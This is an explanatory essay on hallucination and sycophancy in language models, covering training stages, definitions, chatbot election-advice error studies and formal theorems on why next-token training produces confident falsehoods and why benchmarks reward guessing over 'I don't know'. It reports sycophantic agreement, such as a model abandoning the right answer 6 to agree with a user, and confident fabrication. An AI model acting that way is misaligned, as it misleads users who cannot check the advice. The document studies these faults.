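# Hallucination, sycophancy and who pays for language-model advice that users cannot check

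## How language models give advice and what makes it hard to check

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, one small piece at a time, from patterns in a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people type questions to such a model, and people ask about symptoms, contracts, tax forms and leaking boilers. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, about half of US adults used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter used them daily. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the American nonprofit States United of what chatbots tell voters, cites the survey.

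Much of the advice language models give is right, but a model can also confidently state something false (hallucination) or tell users what they would like to hear (sycophancy). People often turn to a chatbot because they can't easily look up the answer, which makes both faults more serious.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build an assistant in stages, beginning with next-token training, also called pretraining. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The model receives the start of a passage, say "Take the tablets with", and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The real passage continues with "food". If the model gave "food" a probability of 0.5, it incurs a penalty of −ln 0.5, or about 0.7; if it gave "food" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the penalty, then moves on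 to more text. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes of a lecture at MIT, write the quantity that training minimises as

L(p̂) = E[ −Σᵢ log p̂(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here x is a text from the training distribution, xᵢ is its i-th token and p̂ is the model, so L is the average penalty per text. The formula has no term for whether a text is true, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in the training text aren't labeled true or false.

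This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If a user types "My head has hurt since yesterday. Should I worry?", a base model may well continue with "It gets worse when I bend down. Has anyone else had this?", because posts on web forums often go on like that. It may also produce an excellent reply, because forums contain those too.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Typically, people write good replies to sample questions and the developer trains the model on them, after which the model answers the headache question instead of producing more forum chatter. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. The model writes two replies to the headache question, one soothing and one that asks how fast the pain came on, and a human rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the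 reward model, to predict which replies raters will prefer, and then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Raters pick the reply that looks better to them, and they may not know any medicine.

Many assistants now search the web before answering. This gives the model more recent text to draw on, but it still produces the reply by predicting text.

### Hallucination, error and stale facts

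A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood produced by a model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples involving its lead author, Adam Kalai. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, three popular chatbots gave three different titles, each with a university and a year. All the titles and years were wrong.

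Researchers first used "hallucination" for text that departed from a source, such as an article the model was summarising. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term spread to any fluent falsehood. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) prefer to keep to the older idea, defining a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or the user's input, whether or not it is true. If a user gives a model a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where the document places them, the answer "Paris" counts as a hallucination. This definition suits an engineer looking for defects, but someone deciding whether to take a tablet cares whether the statement is false.

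*HalluLens* usefully distinguishes outdated answers from hallucinations. A model whose training text ended in September 2023 may answer that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That answer has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024, but the model didn't make it up, because it used to be true. Some researchers list outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) notes in its review of the field. But the two problems need different remedies. A newer source corrects an outdated answer, but it would not have helped with Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that Bang and colleagues invented and a model then described. The model should have said "I don't know" or asked for more information.

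Hallucinations are only one kind of error. A misspelt greeting is not a hallucination, because it deceives nobody. Neither is a wrong date offered as a guess, because the user can see that it may be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* criticises the usual tests for grading such a guess the same as a wrong date stated as fact.

Lying is different, because a liar says something they believe is false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, separates accuracy (whether a model's beliefs match the facts) from honesty (whether its statements match its beliefs). "Belief" is best read as shorthand for the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a different one. A model that hallucinates a birthday has not lied if it was not withholding a better answer. A model that gives the right date when asked neutrally but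 a wrong one under pressure comes much closer to lying.

### Sycophancy and two hard cases

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The standard definition, from Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), is narrower and covers responses that "match user beliefs over truthful responses". A sycophant ordinarily has something to gain, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word assumes human motives. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes replacing the word because a model has no interests to advance. The objection is fair, but the behaviour exists under either name, and anyone can test for it by changing what the user claims to think and seeing whether the answer changes too.

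When a model gives a false answer that the user suggested, it may be agreeing despite having the right answer, or it may not have the right answer at all. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the model's view. The model calls the user brilliant and answers 5. If it answers 6 when asked again without the suggestion, it had the right answer available and dropped it to agree, which is sycophancy. If it still answers 5, the user's opinion made no difference and the model can't do the sum. Vennemeyer and colleagues count only cases where the model passes this neutral check. In real advice, the two faults often occur together. If a tenant writes "my landlord has to return the deposit within ten days, right?" and the model has no reliable answer, a false "yes" is a confident guess that also repeats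 the tenant's belief.

The opposite case is a true answer given only to please the user. Suppose a user believes a mole is harmless and asks a chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot agrees, and the mole is harmless, so the answer is not a hallucination. But if the chatbot would have agreed just as readily that the mole was cancerous, its answer depended on the user's opinion and not on the mole. Vennemeyer and colleagues would classify this as genuine agreement, because their scheme considers only whether the user's claim is correct.

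The definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) does cover this case. It requires a cue from the user, a shift in the response towards that cue, and a resulting loss of what they call epistemic integrity, which includes independence and scrutiny of premises as well as factual grounding. Warmth alone does not qualify. They have tried the definition on only 48 items and call the evidence preliminary. It is also hard to apply to a single reply, which seldom reveals whether the model would have said the opposite to someone else. That is a reason to define sycophancy as a tendency across many replies.

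Models also seem to represent sycophantic and genuine agreement differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity over examples of each and compared the two resulting directions. The directions were almost identical in the early layers (a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction) but had almost nothing in common by layer 25 (about 0.07). Pushing the activity along the sycophantic direction produced more sycophantic agreement and barely changed genuine agreement. The examples were mostly simple sums and one-line facts, which are very different from questions about moles or deposits.

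A model should change its answer when a user adds relevant information, such as that a symptom started after they hit their head. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, where a model abandons a right answer because the user objects without offering anything new, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer when shown evidence. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes the SycEval test for counting any change in correctness after a challenge as sycophancy, including a justified move from wrong to right. Unsupported yielding and rational updating are also hard to separate in practice. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models that more often adopt a user's position also more often adopt the position of a source described as reliable, and that measures that reduced one tendency also reduced the other.

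### Advice that the user cannot check

Advice is unverifiable when the user who must act on it lacks the money, time or knowledge to find out whether it is right, even if an expert could check it in a minute. Whether advice is verifiable therefore depends on the user as well as the answer. For example, a pharmacist can confirm a statement about two drugs at a glance, but a patient who has been given both may have no way to check it.

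Advice about how to vote is among the easier kinds to check. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports a test of seven AI products before that year's US midterm elections, using questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. These figures come from an interim report, and the full methodology was due in November.

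These figures count outdated answers together with invented ones, so they are not hallucination rates. They also don't hold for chatbots in general. Earlier in 2026, States United found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI, though some of those responses were lists of links with very little text that could be wrong. That test did not include Claude or Copilot, which produced three quarters of the clear errors in Gardner's report. The two tests also differed in their questions, states and season.

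A voter can check a registration deadline on the state's election website, because the office that publishes the deadline also administers it. This takes a few minutes, but the voter has to think to look, and ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in only 39.4% of its responses in the States United study. Gardner found that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish, which makes checking harder for users who don't read English.

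A user who has to decide tonight whether a headache needs an ambulance can look up the warning signs a health service publishes, such as pain that peaks within seconds, fever with a stiff neck, or weakness on one side. But the user can't settle from a list whether this particular pain fits it. That takes an examination and perhaps a scan, so the user would have to make the hospital trip they were asking about in order to check the advice.

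The outcome may not show whether the advice was good either. If the chatbot advises waiting and the pain fades, the advice may still have been reckless, and a clear scan doesn't mean that calling an ambulance was wrong.

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Michael Darby and Edi Karni, 1973) added a third category to the familiar distinction between qualities a buyer can judge before paying, like the style of a dress, and those that emerge in use, like the taste of tinned tuna. The buyer cannot judge credence qualities in normal use even after the purchase. Their example is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether the organ was diseased or healthy. Economists now call goods in which such qualities dominate credence goods, and the headache advice is one. A wrong polling date is not, because the voter discovers the error on finding the polling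 station closed, though too late. Darby and Karni were mainly interested in fraud by sellers who both diagnose the problem and charge for the cure. A chatbot usually has no cure to sell, so the comparison holds better for what the buyer can know than for the seller's motives.

It can be reasonable to rely on advice one cannot check. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a layperson can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that an expert has that evidence. Deferring is often more rational than working things out alone, and experts do it too. Hardwig cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it. Whether deferring is rational depends on the reasons for trusting the expert. For a doctor, these include a licence, a track record and colleagues who would object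 to bad advice. A chatbot's fluency is a poor reason to trust it, because a model writes fabrications as fluently as facts. A low measured error rate is a better reason, but users cannot tell from an average over thousands of answers which ones are wrong.

Sycophancy makes a chatbot's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's view 95% of the time when the view is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. A user who began at even odds should be only about 61% confident after the chatbot agrees (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60)). If the chatbot endorses right and wrong views equally often, its agreement gives the user no information about whether the view is right, even if it feels reassuring.

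### Three senses of "inherent"

People often call hallucination and sycophancy inherent in language models. "Inherent" can mean at least three things, and evidence that a fault is inherent in one sense is not evidence that it is inherent in the others.

Calling hallucination or sycophancy inevitable can mean that every possible language model has the fault. This is the strongest version of the claim, and a single counterexample refutes it. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo give one for hallucination, a model that always outputs "I don't know". That model never flatters anyone either. Nobody would want such a model, so the more interesting claim is about useful models, and the sources disagree on it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a formal argument that hallucination is inevitable, while OpenAI rejects inevitability because a model can abstain.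 Much of the disagreement depends on what the proofs count as a hallucination.

A weaker claim is that next-token training produces the fault unless something later corrects it. Testing this claim requires examining the base model, before it is trained on human ratings. Post-training could still correct a fault that is inherent in this sense.

Alternatively, developers may be able to reduce the fault but leave it in because the tests they compete on, or the preferences of raters and customers, reward them for doing so. This explanation is about institutions as much as software, and it could become false if people changed how they grade models.

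The answer may depend on the sense and on which of the two faults is meant. Hallucination could be avoidable in principle and still be what next-token training produces by default. Sycophancy might come more from the raters than from the training text.

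## Whether next-token training makes hallucination unavoidable

Next-token training makes some hallucination unavoidable in a base model if the model fits its training text well and the text contains many facts stated only once. It doesn't make hallucination unavoidable in an assistant, because post-training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the main argument for both claims in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They derive error rates by assuming that every sentence in the training text is true. Real training text contains errors that a model can copy, so they expect real error rates to be higher.

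Proving that a base model must err is difficult because the proof has to allow for models that never do. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that copies random passages from an error-free corpus. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of true text would not err either, though training it would take an impossible amount of data.

### Using a language model to sort true from false

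Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts. The valid ones form a set V, and those containing at least one error form a set E, with |V| and |E| standing for the number of texts in each. Training text comes from a distribution p that gives errors no probability at all. The trained model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate is the probability that it produces a text from E:

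err = p̂(E)

They then set an exercise called Is-It-Valid. An examiner tosses a coin. On heads, the examiner draws a text from p, which produces only valid texts; on tails, the examiner picks one of the errors uniformly at random. The task is to label the text valid or erroneous. Any language model can do this because it assigns a probability p̂(x) to every text x. It labels x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and erroneous otherwise. The threshold 1/|E| is the chance of picking any particular error on tails. The share of the examiner's texts that the model mislabels is err_iiv.

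Theorem 1 connects the two rates:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts above the threshold, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the difference between how often the model produces such texts and how often they occur in real text.

Take someone born on 12 October. Suppose real text always gives that date when the question comes up, but the training sample happens not to include it. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. Three possible models would fare like this:

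| What the model answers | 2 · err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 365 dates, equally often | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always "I don't know" | 1 | 1 | below 0 | 0 |
| Always 12 October | 0 | 0 | below 0 | 0 |

The model that spreads its guesses evenly has no calibration gap, but its answers are nearly always wrong. Abstaining prevents wrong answers but makes the calibration gap as large as possible. A model can be both calibrated and right only if it has already learned the fact.

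The proof splits the texts by whether the model produces them with probability above the threshold, 1/|E|. An error above the threshold adds more than 1/|E| to err. The examiner picks it with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds that much to err_iiv, less than half of what it adds to err.

Below the threshold, the mislabelled texts are valid ones that the model rates too low. Say these make up 30% of real text. They add 15 percentage points to err_iiv, because only half of the examiner's texts come from p. The model must then produce below-threshold texts 30% of the time, give or take δ. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest are errors, which make up at least 30% − |V|/|E| − δ of the output. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

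Theorem 2 extends the result to models that answer questions. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The bound in this proof would apply to any program that matched the same text as well as a next-token model does, even if it didn't produce text one token at a time. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time. They trace the errors to fitting the distribution of text, which is usually done through next-token training.

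### Why training keeps the calibration gap small

Theorem 1 holds for every model, but it is weak when δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that δ should be small after pretraining because of the loss that training minimises.

Suppose an engineer takes a trained model and multiplies the probability of every text above the threshold by some number s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they again sum to 1. Setting s = 1 leaves the model as it was. The loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over real text, and for the adjusted model it works out as

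L(s) = L(1) − p(T) · log s + log( s · p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T) )

When s is above 1, the term with log s is the reduction in loss from making the texts in T more probable, and the final term is the increase in loss from rescaling. At s = 1, the slope of this function is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ.

For instance, if a model produces above-threshold texts 70% of the time but they make up only 60% of real text, the slope is 0.1, and a slightly smaller s would lower the loss, an easy improvement not yet made in training. When no small change to s lowers the loss, δ is zero.

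The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training approaches a point where small changes stop helping. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a large neural network. The kind of calibration involved is also weak. Kalai and colleagues compare it to requiring that a weather forecaster's average forecast match the average frequency of rain. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would be calibrated in this sense.

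Some direct evidence also comes from OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which the preprint reproduces. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers closely matched how often the answers were right, but they matched less closely afterwards.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 relates hallucination to classification, but it gives a number only once err_iiv has been worked out. Theorem 3 gives one for facts that follow no pattern. It assumes that each question c has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list, independently of the answers to all other questions. The training text answers the question with some fixed probability and otherwise gives "I don't know", which counts as valid. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c.

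The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Whatever the training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The singleton rate matters because Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Then about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model states birthdays for such people about as often as real text does, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the model will be wrong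 about 20% of the time. Kalai and colleagues use the same figures, saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* makes this exact. A model's output about an unseen person can't depend on that person's birthday, so the proof can treat the birthday as drawn after training. However the model has labelled the 365 dates, its expected misclassification rate on that person is one half. Theorem 2 doubles this rate, which gives an error rate close to the share of unseen facts.

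The 20% figure is rounded. With 100 million training examples, the guarantee is about 18%, less δ. With a million examples it is under 8%, and with ten thousand it disappears, because the term in √N is then about 0.9. The guarantee is also an average over questions, weighted by how often they appear in the training text. Users who mostly ask about obscure people or rare conditions may see more errors than this, and Kalai and colleagues likewise expect higher rates when questions differ from those in training.

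No general bound can do much better. Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm that is perfectly calibrated (δ = 0) and, again with probability at least 99%, satisfies

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

The algorithm memorises every answer in the training data. For any other question, it abstains at exactly the rate found in real text and otherwise picks an answer at random. This also helps explain why adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model learns to match the rate of abstention in the text, and for unseen facts it has to guess the rest of the time.

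Unlike most birthdays, each country's capital appears many times in training text, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero and the lower bound on errors drops below zero. A bound below zero doesn't prove that a model will get capitals right, but in practice models rarely get them wrong. The same is true of Einstein's birthday, but not of one that appears in a single obituary.

Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns tested the link between singletons and hallucination in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). In controlled simulations, they varied the share of facts that appeared once, which they call monofacts. Hallucination rose roughly linearly from about zero as that share grew. They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to some training examples. Doing this with 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases,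 and the effect was greatest where monofacts were common.

Both findings fit the theory, since a larger δ leaves room for fewer errors. The pattern appeared even though a corpus of that size has only about 5,000 examples, far too few for Theorem 3 to guarantee anything. But results from simulations with small models may not apply to ChatGPT. Calculating a singleton rate also requires the training data, which companies rarely release for commercial models, as Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation*.

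### How far the theorem reaches

A model can escape the bound by abstaining. The preprint describes a simple system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so by Theorem 1 it must be badly calibrated. The calibration is bad because the system doesn't imitate the text that people write. Kalai and colleagues want post-training to push assistants toward abstaining, and in the *Nature* paper they present hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

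Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, their counterexample works, and it is of some use, unlike a model that only outputs "I don't know". It is less clear that a general assistant could do as well, because the database answers a fixed list of questions, while people ask chatbots about anything. The theorem supports the middle sense of "inherent", that next-token training produces hallucination unless something later corrects it. Whether developers correct it depends partly on whether the tests they compete on reward guessing.

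Wanting a model that is badly calibrated by δ is less odd than it may seem, because δ compares how often a model produces certain texts with how often people write them. Calibration usually means that when a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, it rains nine times in ten. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) observes that a high probability under the distribution of real text means "typical, not correct". Typical and correct text coincide in Theorem 1 only to the extent that Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training data. Without that assumption, a model could match its training text perfectly and repeat a popular myth exactly as often as people do. Conversely, an assistant could imitate the internet poorly and still judge well when its own answers are right.

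The GPT-4 plots don't close this gap because they come from a multiple-choice test. There the next token is the answer (A, B, C or D), so predicting the token well is nearly the same task as judging the answer well. In ordinary advice, a model can word one claim in hundreds of ways and split its probability among them, so the probability of any one sentence is weak evidence of whether the claim is true.

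The theorem is also weak where there are few ways to be wrong. "Can I take these two tablets together?" may have only one wrong answer. In that case |V|/|E| is at least 1, and the bound in Theorem 1 guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result, Theorem 4, for questions with exactly one right answer among at least C choices and no option to abstain:

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can achieve at any threshold. For a yes-or-no question, the error rate is therefore at least opt. This bound depends on how well that type of model suits the problem, not on the singleton rate.

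Fabricated references need this second explanation. Publishers and authors advertise their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on a journal's site, a personal web page and a CV, and in other papers' bibliographies. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues conjecture that the model itself may be a poor fit for the task, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, but they don't measure this.

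Two simpler cases show what a poor fit looks like. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it has only "out of" to work from, so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, its error rate is at least one half, however much text it trains on. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar limitation when researchers asked it how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, correctly counted one D without any extra facts by spelling the word letter by letter.

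An assistant with retrieval can search for someone's birthday and add the page it finds to the prompt. Whether it answers correctly then depends on whether the page contains the date and the model reads it correctly, rather than on how often the date appeared in training. Some questions will still have no answer to find, such as the birthday of a person who has never published it. According to the preprint, search may also do nothing for mistakes like the letter count. Theorem 1 holds for any model, including one with search, but the singleton rate of the pretraining text no longer predicts how often a model with search will be wrong.

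### Other proofs of inevitability

Researchers have reached similar-sounding conclusions in several other ways. Some of these results concern how often a model hallucinates, while others show only that it must do so at least once.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, is the forerunner of Theorem 3. It has no questions and no "I don't know": the model simply produces statements. Kalai and Vempala assume that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that the training text offers no way to tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. In the version that Das and Srivastava restate, with probability at least 1 − ε,

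hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − 2K/(ε|U|)

The missing mass is the probability that a new statement drawn from the source is absent from the training text. K is the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| is the number of statements, true or false, that are absent from the training text. As with Theorem 3, a much better bound is impossible, because an algorithm that mixes memorised facts with random unseen statements can be calibrated while hallucinating at a rate close to the missing mass.

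Das and Srivastava found that, in this framework, even a model that gives up calibration can't avoid hallucination unless it stops "innovating", their term for producing statements absent from the training text. At most K of the |U| unseen statements are true, and nothing distinguishes the true ones, so any particular unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|. A model that gives even one of them some probability therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. This holds whether the model spreads probability over many unseen statements, almost all of which are false, or concentrates it on one, which is probably false. It also holds however large the training corpus is, as long as the model keeps innovating.

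This result depends mostly on the assumption that unseen truths and falsehoods look alike, so it is less of an advance on Theorem 1 than it sounds. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, since a model that has learned to add can correctly state that 417 + 296 = 713 even if no one has ever written that sum down. The framework also defines truth only by the source, so if the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. The result still allows a model to avoid hallucinating by abstaining, because "I don't know" is hardly a new statement.

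Das and Srivastava also tested simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. Innovation closely tracked hallucination, whether the judges were human readers or any of four language models. But the judges decided only whether a generated text could be a review, not whether anything in it was true, so the test is better evidence about garbled text than about confident falsehoods.

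Computability arguments start from the fact that a language model is a computer program. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) classifies a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues as an argument of this kind. The basic idea is to number all the models in a list and all the possible questions, then define the right answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number outputs. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong.

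An argument like this doesn't show how often models hallucinate. It would hold even if a model gave only one wrong answer in a trillion, and the question it got wrong need not resemble anything a patient or tenant would ask. The argument also counts "I don't know" as a failure, because only the right answer is acceptable. Under the definition of hallucination used here, a model that admits it can't solve a problem hasn't hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues likewise count "I don't know" as a valid response to a hard computation, such as decrypting a message without the key.

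Another line of theory treats learning as a game. An opponent picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a collection that the learner knows in advance, then reveals its strings one by one. At each step the learner must produce a string that belongs to the language and that the opponent hasn't yet revealed. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that if the collection is countable (its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. This counts against inevitability, but only to a limited extent, because the number of errors may be enormous and the original algorithm might produce only a vanishing fraction of the language. Later work raised that fraction to a half.

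Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) prove in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that for any rate β above 0 and up to 1, there is an uncountable collection for which the lowest long-run hallucination rate that any algorithm can guarantee is β. For another uncountable collection, the opponent can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. But there are only countably many computer programs, so every uncountable collection includes languages that no program can recognise. It is hard to see what such a language would correspond to in medical or legal advice.

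Guo and Li's own theorem is closer to practice, and it gives a reason to doubt that models can simply abstain. To abstain at the right moments, a model needs memory to distinguish the facts it has learned from other plausible statements. Guo and Li assume that the training data are perfect, that training finds the best possible solution, and that the model may reject anything it hasn't seen. They also assume that true statements are a tiny share of the plausible ones. The model gives each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the usual logarithmic penalty applies to its mistakes.

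One might expect a model short of memory to forget some facts, or to give doubtful statements middling scores. Guo and Li prove that the best use of limited memory is to give every true fact the same high score, give most false statements a score of zero, and give a fraction q of the false statements exactly the same high score as the facts. The fraction depends only on memory:

bits of memory per fact = log₂(1/q)

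With 10 bits per fact, q is 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit halves it. But there are ten trillion possible 13-digit identity numbers, so a model with 10 bits per fact would still confidently accept almost ten billion false ones.

No confidence threshold can remove these errors, because the false statements have the same score as the true ones. More generally, Guo and Li show that any rule for accepting or rejecting statements can reduce false acceptances only by using more memory or rejecting more true facts. As the number of possible statements grows without limit, eliminating false acceptances takes unlimited memory, unless the model rejects everything.

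Guo and Li's experiments came fairly close to the theory. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The models gave some false strings the same high scores as true ones, and their scores carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a language model with two billion parameters on 10,000 identity numbers or book numbers, and the excess was between 14% and 22% across twelve runs. Recognising strings is much simpler than giving advice, but the theorem doesn't require facts to be rare in the training text, so it might also help explain the invented references.

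This limit applies to a given amount of memory, not to language models in general. Storing all 10,000 identity numbers exactly would take about 31 bits each, or less than 40 kilobytes in total. A neural network can hold many times that much, but Guo and Li argue that training uses little of the space for isolated facts, because grammar and reasoning do more to reduce the loss. In a database, facts don't compete with grammar and reasoning for space, which is one reason why letting a model look things up helps.

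## Why hallucination survives later training

Post-training has made hallucination less common, but assistants still invent answers after it. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's described an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The researchers meant the Production Guild of Great Britain, but "I don't know" would also have been reasonable.

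One explanation for why hallucination survives later training is the way developers test models. On most tests, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, so a model scores better by guessing than by answering "I don't know".

### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being correct. On a test of this kind, the expected score for giving it is

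p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and the score for abstaining is 0. The model should therefore answer whenever p is above zero, however small it is. Kalai and colleagues prove that some answer always meets this condition. If there are finitely many possible answers and at least one is correct, their probabilities add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero.

If a model guesses the answers to 3,650 questions about birthdays it has never seen, it will get about 10 right and state about 3,640 false dates. A model that abstains on all of them misleads nobody, but it scores zero and ranks lower on a test that counts only correct answers.

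On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told the models in each question that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore had at least as much knowledge as o4-mini, and its accuracy was lower in the first test because it abstained.

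Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential tests score "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some issues, which may include hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. A model could therefore score higher by inventing an answer than by abstaining. Automated graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

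Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and which version of a model to release. If one version scores two points lower because it declines to answer more often, an engineer has a reason to drop it. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises test scores, but this part of the argument is less certain. They don't document a company rejecting a more cautious model for its lower score, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy.

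### How large the penalty has to be

A test can discourage guessing by taking points away for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L. The expected score for answering is then

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The table applies the rule to four penalties. The last column gives the expected score for an answer that is 60% likely to be correct.

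| Penalty L | Answer only if p is above | Expected score at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

If a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving at L = 1 but not at L = 3. An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by awarding L/(1 + L) of a point for each abstention and nothing for an error. At L = 3, "I don't know" would earn three quarters of a point.

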